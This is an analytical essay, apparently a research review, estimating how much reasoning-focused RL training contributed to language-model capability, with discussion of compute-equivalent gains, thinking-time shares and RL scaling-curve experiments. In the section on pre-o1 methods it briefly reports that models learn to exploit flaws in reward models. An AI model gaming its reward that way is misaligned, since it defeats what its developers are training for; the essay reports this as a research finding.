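On the tests where it helped most, reasoning training was worth ten times the compute, about as much in one step as the field's shared progress over almost two years. Mertens and colleagues estimate that all the improvements shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024 were worth 7.5 times the compute on MMLU-Pro and 11 times on MATH Level 5.

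The gain from reasoning training looks less exceptional beside other changes made after pretraining. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, lists an earlier estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training techniques were usually worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Ho and Berg had also thought reasoning training was roughly on a par with many of these techniques, but that it stood out because it helped with more kinds of task.

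### How far to trust the figure

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain which model o1 or o3 started from. Ho and Berg call GPT-4o and o3 their most speculative pair, because o3 may have started from GPT-4.1. If it did, part of its gain came from a better starting model. The Claude comparison has the same weakness. Even comparing DeepSeek's well-documented V3 and R1 doesn't fully isolate the gain from reasoning training, because V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an early version of R1.

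A curve fitted to a handful of models can also be badly off. After allowing for compute, company and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as effectively on MATH Level 5. A tenfold difference between two models from the same company is therefore not unusual. It is informative here only because the two are supposed to share a base model.

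This variation can distort the last step of the calculation, which divides by the compute that GPT-4o actually used, whether or not GPT-4o lies on the curve. If GPT-4o was already twice as efficient as the older GPT models that set the curve, reasoning training would account for a factor of only 4.5, and GPT-4o's own efficiency would account for the remaining factor of 2. Ho and Berg warn of an error in the other direction. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes the curve steeper than compute alone would. A steeper curve reaches o1's score with less compute, so the estimated gain is smaller. It isn't clear which error is larger.

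Contamination may also have inflated the scores, since a model may have seen benchmark questions in training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found no clear evidence of this in frontier models' results on the 2025 AIME. GPQA and MATH are older, though, so their questions have had more time to leak into training data.

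The choice of tests probably matters more. Ho and Berg compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had pairs. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. But they also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, so ease of checking doesn't explain every case. Several of them beat GPT-4.5 there, even though GPT-4.5 probably had more training compute. Still, benchmarks need answers that can be scored, and so does RL, so an average over benchmarks will overstate the gain on ordinary work.

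Zhang and colleagues provide a useful comparison on this point. For several thousand open models, they estimated the best score that post-training could reach from a given amount of pretraining compute, and followed this ceiling from 2022 to March 2025. It kept rising on MATH Level 5 but stayed nearly still on GPQA, so several years of ordinary post-training had done little for GPQA at fixed compute. If Ho and Berg's factor of 9 is even roughly right, reasoning training did something there that earlier techniques had not. (The two groups tested models under different conditions, and GPQA Diamond is only the hardest part of GPQA.)

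Based on the evidence, the gain on mathematics and science questions was roughly tenfold, though it could easily be threefold or thirtyfold for a particular model and test. This estimate doesn't carry over to tasks that nobody can score.

### Training or thinking time

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking on or off, which let Ho and Berg estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking. With thinking off, its advantage over 3.5 Sonnet should come from training. With thinking on, the advantage comes from both, so dividing it by the advantage with thinking off gives the contribution of thinking. The two contributions were about equal. Because they multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each.

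Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, because it still worked through problems in its visible reply. Extended thinking increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20. As Ho and Berg acknowledged, some of the apparent gain from training therefore came from longer answers.

Ord corrected for this by comparing the two models at the same length. He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through the points for different thinking budgets. He then measured how far below the line 3.5 Sonnet scored at its own, much shorter length. That gap is the part of the gain that RL added without more tokens, and the rest of the gain needed longer answers. The table gives his figures in percentage points, and its last column is a recalculation explained below.

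| Benchmark | RL at the old length | Longer answers | Share from longer answers | Share if credit is averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord writes that RL notably improved performance at a fixed answer length, but improved it much more by enabling the model to benefit from answers about 30 times as long. The larger gain requires extra computation for every question a user asks.

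Ord used one pair of models, and his straight line cannot continue forever because scores stop at 100%. He reports that with S-shaped curves, the boost from RL is still well below the boost from longer thinking. If 3.7 Sonnet started from a better model than 3.5 Sonnet, part of the gap he credits to RL came from that starting model, which would strengthen his conclusion.

A rough check by another method also supports Ord. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared how many tokens models with different amounts of training needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,000 that the others needed. At that ratio, making answers ten times as long has about the same effect as using seven times the training compute, so length alone could account for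 most of o1's factor of 9. But the ratio comes from comparing whole groups of models, and it assumes that a model can make good use of the extra tokens.

On some tests, longer thinking stops helping almost immediately. *ReasonLab* (2026), an evaluation on multiple-choice questions, found that switching reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the thinking budget eightfold then added 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. The models used only 7% to 20% of their budget at the medium setting, so an eightfold increase did not mean eight times as much thinking. Ord's steady trend applies to harder problems, where models continue to make use of extra tokens.

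### Why the two parts do not separate

The usual reply to Ord is that RL made long reasoning useful. Older models gained little from instructions to think for longer, so most of the 28 points that he attributes to longer answers on MATH Level 5 would not have existed without RL. Ord agrees that RL unlocked them, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to credit the gain to RL or to longer answers.

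His method adds RL first, at the old length, and then adds length. The reverse order would first let 3.5 Sonnet write 30 times as much and then add RL. If 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing from the extra length, all 34 points would be attributed to RL. Neither order is more correct, so a common compromise is to average the two, which is known as a Shapley decomposition (Mertens and colleagues use one to divide differences in scores among compute, company and shared progress). On MATH Level 5, longer answers would then account for 14 of the 34 points, or 41%, which is the average of 28 points in his order and 0 in the reverse.

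This average depends on a guess about an experiment that nobody has published. If 3.5 Sonnet could have gained 10 points from the extra tokens without RL, the share attributed to length would rise to 56%. Developers can also use inference compute to sample many answers and choose among them, which works even for a model without reasoning training. The averaged shares are closer to Ho and Berg's even split than to Ord's figures, but the two calculations use different units, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

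Experiments on small models confirm that training changes how much a model gains from longer thinking. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) applied RL on mathematics problems to Qwen3.5-4B, which already reasoned at length. They cut off every attempt at about 4,000 tokens and gave no reward for unfinished ones. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original when both were allowed 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were allowed 64,000. It had learned to finish in about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original used 27,000 when allowed.

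The measured contribution of RL therefore depends on the length at which the models are compared. In this experiment, it is a large gain at one length and a large loss at another. Ord measured his gap at 3.5 Sonnet's length, which is the natural choice for measuring what RL added without extra length, but a comparison at 3.7 Sonnet's length would have given a different figure.

Part of the gain at short lengths also came from answering before the tokens ran out. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted the original model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its score on GPQA Diamond rose by 56.2 points without any training. The same change added only 8.9 points on AIME problems, so there the trained model must have learned more than when to stop. When they made the trained model continue past its answer by adding the word "Wait", its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit did not improve. The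 shorter training had changed how the model reasoned, and using more tokens could not restore the performance it had lost.

RL can also raise the best performance a model can reach, however long it thinks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that longer outputs are a large part of how RL helps, but points to long software tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. *Beyond Compression* (2026) found something similar in mathematics by giving models many tries at each problem. On easy problems, post-training mostly reduced the number of tries needed, since the base model would have solved them with more tries. On hard problems, models with enough post-training found answers that the base model did not. Imitation training on another model's solutions was enough to produce this result, so the result is not evidence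 for RL in particular.

It makes little sense to attribute a percentage of this kind of gain to longer thinking, because the gain requires both a better model and enough tokens to think with. A task that takes 100,000 tokens is impossible for a model that becomes incoherent after 2,000, and also for a better model limited to 2,000.

### Whether longer thinking stays expensive

A task may need fewer tokens a year later. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year because of cheaper hardware, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and more concise reasoning.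 Ruiloba Portilla also finds that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. Part of the gain that Ord attributed to inference in 2025 now comes from training.

A model will use more tokens on a day's work than on an hour's, just as a person would need more time, so higher token use doesn't always mean that the model is thinking harder about a problem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only when the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a human would charge for the task. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* applied this test to data from the evaluator METR, using the longest tasks that each model completed half the time, and found that the cost ratio was not rising from model to model.

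This is a good objection to forecasts that AI labour will become steadily less affordable, but it doesn't undermine Ord's split for Claude. Both Claude models answered the same benchmark questions, so the 30-fold increase in tokens came from more work on the same tasks.

### The choice of denominator

Ho and Berg infer a major algorithmic innovation from the small rise in total training compute, which was most likely under 20% for the reasoning models they looked at. Ord supposes the rise was about 1% for the first reasoning models, but he takes its small size as a sign that RL started from a very low base.

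The arithmetic allows both readings. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 can be set against any of three inputs.

| Input | Growth in the input | A tenfold gain then looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | 1.01 to 1.2 times | 8 to 10 times more from each unit of compute |
| RL compute | perhaps 1,000 times | a gain that grows as the cube root of RL compute |
| Tokens per answer | about 30 times | a gain that grows more slowly than the length of answers |

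The figure for RL compute is only an illustration, taken from OpenAI's chart of AIME scores during training, on which o1's run covers about three orders of magnitude. If RL compute grew 1,000-fold and the gain was tenfold, effective compute rose as RL compute to the power of one-third, which corresponds to σ = 0.33 in the simple model of the previous section. This requires no new ideas along the way, provided the recipe is there at the start.

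Both explanations therefore predict a small increase in the total. Ho and Berg infer a major innovation from that small increase, but they can do so only by assuming that no important component of the total grew a great deal, and one important component did grow that much.

Measuring against RL compute has its own problem, because the multiple depends on the starting point. If GPT-4o received no RL for reasoning, no multiple can be calculated for o1, and "scaling" is an odd word for adding RL where there was none. The case for scaling is much better for the later increases, which started above zero and may have used much the same method.

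Neither measure includes thinking time. If total training compute stays flat while the cost of each answer rises 30-fold, a statistic based on training compute will count the whole improvement as software progress. By Ord's figures, much of o1's apparent efficiency came from shifting costs from training to answering each question.

### No measured rate for post-training

A single jump of about tenfold, whatever caused it, isn't enough to estimate a rate of progress. That would require measuring the gains from post-training over several generations of models and knowing how much compute each generation received. Companies rarely publish those amounts.

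In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho estimates that software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate is his overall judgement rather than a calculation. He explains that existing estimates mostly reflect pretraining and that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The only annual rate he lists for post-training is threefold, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave in its safety policy without explaining its reasoning.

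Some estimates for training as a whole are higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability fell. It found a 16-fold fall per year using the median trend and about a 60-fold fall using a weighted average. Its data mix reasoning models with older ones. A reasoning model can reach an old capability level with less training partly because it thinks for longer, so some of that fall again comes from shifting compute from training to inference.

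This gap in the evidence had not closed by late 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on four estimates of efficiency progress, which cover pretraining, the price of inference and image classification, but none isolates post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, has no newer estimate of post-training progress either.

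Trends in capability are easier to measure, but they don't show how much each change contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures. On three of them, it found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, then a trend two to three times as steep as the one for other models. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so we cannot tell from the dates which of them steepened the trend.

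## What scaling curves show about compute and recipe

Training experiments can sometimes separate the effects of compute and recipe, which release dates can't do when both changed at once. A developer can produce a scaling curve by testing a model at intervals during RL and plotting its scores against the compute used so far. As long as the recipe stays the same, more compute moves the model along its curve. A better recipe puts the model on a different curve, where the same compute gives a higher score. With full curves for two successive models, we could see how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from a better recipe.

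Scaling curves usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase takes up the same width. A better recipe may reach the same scores with less compute, which shifts the curve left. It may also reach scores that the old recipe never would, which raises the curve's ceiling. A better base model can have both effects too, so a change in the curve is evidence of a better recipe only if the base model stayed the same.

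### OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two plots of the model's AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against inference compute, which the model uses to think. Neither compute axis has numbers, but Ord reads each as covering almost exactly a hundredfold range. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

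The chart from o3's launch, which uses another version of the AIME, shows roughly the same gain from RL compute as the o1 chart. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15 or 16 points for each tenfold increase. In log-odds, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 0.7 in both charts, while each tenfold increase in thinking adds about 1.4.

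Ord then compares RL with pretraining and concludes that RL scales poorly. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute has about the same effect as 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, such a step would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip in the data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

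The millionfold figure is fragile because it comes from multiplying two rough exponents. If RL needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would be about 30,000-fold. Ord also notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received, so this comparison doesn't test his estimate.

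In the o3 chart, o3's points continue o1's trend. If a better recipe had produced most of o3's improvement, its points should have jumped above o1's line. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* likewise described the work as retracing the path of pretraining, where more compute had brought better performance. This is decent evidence that scaling was the main cause of the step from o1 to o3. It is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI also raised inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, and some of the rise along the "training compute" axis may come from longer answers.

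The charts are less informative about how o1 came about. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, and the RL curve for o1 starts at about 33%, so much of the improvement came before the curve's first point. That early improvement could have come from smaller amounts of RL, imitation training, or whatever made RL start working, and a new idea would have mattered most at that stage.

### Whether the slope is fixed

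Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 that the evidence was too limited for strong conclusions. The axes have no numbers, there are few points to fit a line to, and scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders don't know.

A commenter on Ord's essay argued that a constant inefficiency in RL would not explain the shallow slope of its scaling curve. Ord had connected the slope to the small amount of information in a reward. He estimated that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation in RL as in pretraining. But if RL needed 10,000 times as much compute at every stage, the curve would move four tenfold steps to the right and keep its shape, and the next tenfold increase in compute would add as much as before. The inefficiency would have to grow during training to flatten the curve.

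Answers that get longer during training could cause this. Suppose the average answer lengthens in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length. R1-Zero's answers did grow steadily during training, so this explanation is plausible. The slope would then depend partly on the limit the developer sets on answer length, though such a limit has drawbacks, as the 4,000-token experiment with Qwen3.5-4B showed.

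Epoch AI's main reply was that better recipes have probably steepened the curve since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks. It cited experiments in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of another, although they used much less compute than OpenAI did. It also suggested that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute while RL was a small part of the cost.

If that is right, developers had neglected research on efficient RL as well as spending on RL. The first efficiency improvements may then have been unusually easy to find, so a rapid gain from better recipes in 2025 could reflect catch-up and would not guarantee the same pace later.

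### A formula for the curve

The experiments that Epoch AI cited come from Khatri and colleagues, who set out to make RL runs predictable. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the pass rate R to RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

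R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point. Halving C_mid has the same effect as doubling the compute, so the constant inefficiency the commenter describes would change C_mid but not B.

The formula predicted long runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half closely followed it. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the real curve levelled off near 65%. Three repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so smaller differences between recipes mean little.

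### A worked example

Khatri and colleagues found A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours for the standard version of ScaleRL, their recommended recipe. If the model starts at a pass rate of 30%, it can gain at most 31 points. At 20,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.127, which raised to the power 1.92 is 0.019. The model has then made 1/1.019, or 98%, of its possible gain, so its pass rate is 60.4%.

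The table adds two other curves with the same starting point. One has the same B and C_mid but a ceiling of 0.52, which Khatri and colleagues measured for an earlier version of the recipe with a rounding problem. The other uses their fitted values for ScaleRL with answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 (A = 0.645, B = 1.89, C_mid = 11,272). The bottom row extrapolates beyond any of their runs.

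| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 0.52 | ScaleRL | ScaleRL with longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.5% | 42.0% | 31.3% |
| 20,000 | 51.6% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| 200,000 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 64.4% |

Each column shows the effect of compute, and each row shows the effect of the recipe. In the ScaleRL column, one tenfold increase in compute adds 18 points and the next adds less than one. A slope measured over part of a curve, such as Ord's, is therefore a poor guide to gains at higher compute.

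The table also shows why it is hard to express the benefit of a better recipe as a multiple of compute, or compute-equivalent gain. The recipe with the lower ceiling needs 1.3 times as much compute as ScaleRL to reach 40%, 2.4 times as much to reach 50%, and 4.6 times as much to reach 51.5%. It can't reach 53% with any amount of compute. The size of the gain therefore depends on the score used for the comparison.

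A developer who moves from the weaker recipe at 2,000 GPU-hours to ScaleRL at 20,000 would gain 21.9 points. Changing the recipe first adds 3.5 points, and the extra compute then adds 18.4. Raising compute first adds 13.1 points, and the new recipe then adds 8.8. The recipe's share of the gain is therefore 16% or 40%, depending on the order. Even with both curves fully known, part of the gain comes from combining the new recipe with more compute, as it did for training and thinking time.

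The curve for longer answers is far below the standard curve at 2,000 GPU-hours and overtakes it only at about 35,000. A developer who compared the two settings in small experiments would therefore choose the worse one for a large run. Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern with larger batches, which also started slower and ended higher.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

To find out what made a recipe good, Khatri and colleagues first tested each change by adding it to an ordinary recipe. They then combined the best options into ScaleRL and trained versions that each lacked one of them, using 16,000 GPU-hours per version.

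| Choice | Added to an ordinary recipe | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Similar ceiling |
| CISPO, a different rule for turning rewards into updates | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling, slower progress |
| Ignoring problems where every attempt got the same result | Higher ceiling | Similar ceiling |
| Generating attempts continuously instead of in alternating phases | Similar ceiling, much faster progress | Similar ceiling |
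| Scaling rewards across a whole batch | Little difference | Similar ceiling |

The precision change is mundane but important. During RL, some chips generate attempts while others update the model, and the two groups run different software. Because of small rounding differences, they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, so the errors affect training. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers reduces these errors, and in the ordinary recipe this raised the ceiling by 9 points.

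Removing the same fix from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because CISPO is less sensitive to such errors, but it hurt a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Several of these changes seem to prevent the same failure, so once a recipe includes one of them, the others matter less. Adding up separately measured improvements would therefore count some of the gain twice.

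*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) divides the choices into those that can move the ceiling (data, checker quality, context length and model architecture) and those that more directly affect efficiency (the update rule, sampling and numerical precision). This fits the removal experiments but not the addition experiments, in which precision and the update rule moved the ceiling a great deal. The division may hold only for a recipe that already works well.

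Khatri and colleagues also re-created recipes published by DeepSeek, MiniMax and others on their own 8-billion-parameter model. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit, so the comparison partly measures how well each recipe suited this model and these settings.

These results are good evidence that recipes matter. With the model and data fixed, the weaker recipes levelled off at scores that ScaleRL passed, and more compute would not have closed the gap. But ScaleRL combines only existing methods. Its advantage came from testing them carefully at a large enough scale, which took most of a 400,000-GPU-hour budget. This is a different kind of research from coming up with an unusually good idea, and it depends heavily on compute for experiments, but it would still count as software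 progress.

Longer answers, larger batches and larger models also raised the ceiling. Scout reached 0.71, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. None of these changes requires a new idea, but each increases the compute needed for a training step. A higher ceiling can therefore come from using more compute per step rather than from a better method.

### Other scaling studies

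Several groups have since fitted RL scaling curves, most of them using language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, instead trained small agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their fitted laws predicted performance well at up to 100 times more compute, but in Craftax the best model size shrank as compute grew over part of the range. They argue that a given RL environment need not have a scaling law. This is a useful warning for developers who apply RL to new kinds of task, but it is not direct evidence about reasoning models.

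Among language models, the size of the base model changes the curve even when the recipe does not. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied one recipe to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of problems each model failed, L, and found that log L fell in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rose. The line was steeper for larger models, following

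k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where k is the slope, N is the number of parameters, and K_max and N₀ are constants. The slope can never exceed K_max, and the benefit of extra size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted the slope for the largest one, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models.

Longer pretraining has a similar effect. Shen and colleagues found that their chess models improved faster under RL after pretraining on more games, and that the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its text) strongly predicted the score after a given amount of RL. They found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using checkpoints taken after between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

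So a steeper curve for a newer model might reflect a better recipe, a larger base model or more pretraining. This slightly weakens Epoch AI's suggestion. RL may well have become more efficient since o3, but part of any improvement would come from the base model. The same problem affects the o3 chart. If o3 started from a better base model than o1, as it may have, then part of the gain along their shared line could come from the base model, leaving even less to attribute to the recipe.

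The settings also have to change as compute grows. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested different ways to split a fixed number of attempts between attempts per problem, problems per step and number of steps. They used three language models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. Scores rose quickly but flattened early with few attempts per problem, and rose more slowly but for longer with many. The best number of attempts per problem therefore increased with the budget, until it levelled off. In one series of runs that tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem, 512 remained the best.

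A developer that wants the best result at every budget therefore has to keep changing settings, and the line through those best results joins points from many separate curves. OpenAI's charts may show such lines. ScaleRL's fitted curve goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain within a tenfold increase in compute, while OpenAI's AIME scores kept climbing over four tenfold increases. A larger model and a wider range of problem difficulty could explain the more gradual rise. But OpenAI may also have improved its settings and tasks along the way, in which case part of the apparent movement along one curve would come from improvements to the recipe.

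Short training runs cannot show whether a scaling curve will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model: an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which never does. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over those steps. They then trained to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the average score of the one trained on mathematics and code began to flatten, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

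The same early data can fit two forecasts equally well, one in which RL has a long way to go and one in which it is about to level off. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to forecast from a rising curve. Shen and colleagues used a straight line in most of their work because their runs were too short to identify a ceiling.

Predictions are also less reliable for problems unlike those used in training. For the Qwen model, both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but coding and planning scores less well. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely improved code or science scores, and that larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems drawn from the same collection as the training set, which is the most favourable case for prediction. We can therefore infer little from a curve for competition mathematics about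 how much RL it would take to improve at office work or long research projects.

### What frontier developers have not published

Frontier developers presumably have much better curves than these. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes predicting the learning curve as a simple idea that is hard to copy, and as a poorly kept secret among the groups working on it. Developers mostly publish a finished model and sometimes a chart. They have little reason to show a run that levelled off early, so the public charts probably make progress look smoother than it was.

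Outsiders therefore can't make the comparison from the worked example, which needed scores for both recipes at both amounts of compute. We have scores for o1 and o3 only at each model's own compute, with its own recipe and possibly its own base model. No one has published a score for o1's recipe at o3's compute. The straight line in the launch chart suggests that compute produced most of the improvement, but without that score we can't rule out that a better recipe with a slightly shallower curve produced the same points.

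Developers of leading models have not published where their recipes level off or how far along the curve they have already moved. Experiments on open models can't fill this gap because they are much smaller. The longest ScaleRL run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a far smaller model.

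## The case that new ideas did the work

The catch-up scaling explanation requires that developers could have gained from spending more on RL before 2024. Small budgets alone don't prove this, because extra compute achieves little without a training method that works. We would need to know what researchers had already tried, and why it hadn't worked, to tell whether developers had overlooked RL or didn't yet know how to make it work.

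### What researchers tried before o1

Before o1, developers mainly used RL to make language models more agreeable to their users. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trains the language model to score well with the reward model. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* explains that the training also needs two more models: a critic, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer, and a reference copy of the original model, which the trained model must stay close to.

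More compute for this recipe would probably not have produced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons:

- A language model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because it found that longer training with them could lead to this.
- A critic has trouble with long reasoning, since the model may later retract what it has written so far.
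- PPO usually charges a penalty at every token for departing from the reference model. The penalty adds up over a long answer, so it may discourage the long working that reasoning models rely on.

Other methods, such as STaR from 2022, came closer. In STaR, a model writes out its working for many problems, and researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the process. STaR uses the same training signal as R1-Zero, a check of the final answer, but it discards the wrong attempts, while R1-Zero's algorithm also trains the model to make them less likely.

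Several groups instead rewarded each step of a solution. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up because it is hard to define a step, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, and the model doing the judging is again open to exploitation. DeepSeek also tried the tree search that had worked for Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could branch, which could leave the search stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a model to evaluate half-finished solutions, which DeepSeek found hard to train.

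DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't show these methods can't work. This seems right, at least for step rewards. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, report that rewarding progress within a solution let models solve hard problems they had not solved with a right-or-wrong reward.

Researchers had worked on reasoning for years, and much of that work went into methods more elaborate than the one that succeeded. This counts against the idea that the whole problem was neglected. It is less clear that anyone had properly tested the simple approach of running thousands of steps of RL on a strong model and rewarding only right answers. DeepSeek remarks that few studies had used RL to improve reasoning.

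### Algorithm, reward or base model

R1's algorithm, GRPO, was not the decisive step. It replaces the critic with the group comparison described earlier, which saves memory and computation. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek found that PPO did much worse than GRPO when one setting was at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well when it was 1.0. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes another group that got long reasoning from ordinary PPO with a right-or-wrong reward.

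Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six RL algorithms, including both of these, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For all six, the trained model's first-try score was about 42.6 to 43.9 points below the share of problems the base model could solve in 256 tries. Khatri and colleagues found larger differences between whole recipes in their much longer runs, so algorithms may matter more at scale. Still, the PPO result suggests that a researcher could easily have missed the effect, since one poor default hid much of it.

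The simpler reward has a better claim to being a new idea. A program that compares answers is hard to exploit, so training can continue for thousands of steps. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it also left out the imitation stage that normally comes first, arguing that answers written by people often omit the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn. Both changes removed something from the standard recipe and took almost no work, but somebody had to realise that they would help.

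The base model mattered at least as much. DeepSeek first tried RL on a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. DeepSeek reports three runs of roughly 10,000 steps each:

| Base model | AIME 2024 score after RL |
|---|---|
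| Qwen2-Math-7B | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 77.9% |

This is not a controlled experiment, because the models come from different families and each step takes more compute with a larger model. But the method was broadly the same, and the scores differ by a factor of more than three.

The first row is also the best evidence on timing. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so one might suspect that V3 had picked up its reasoning from them. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and DeepSeek chose it to rule out exposure to a reasoning model's output. RL took it to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 contest, whose questions did not yet exist when Qwen released the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. (Its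 success where DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter model had failed suggests that heavy pretraining on mathematics can partly make up for small size.)

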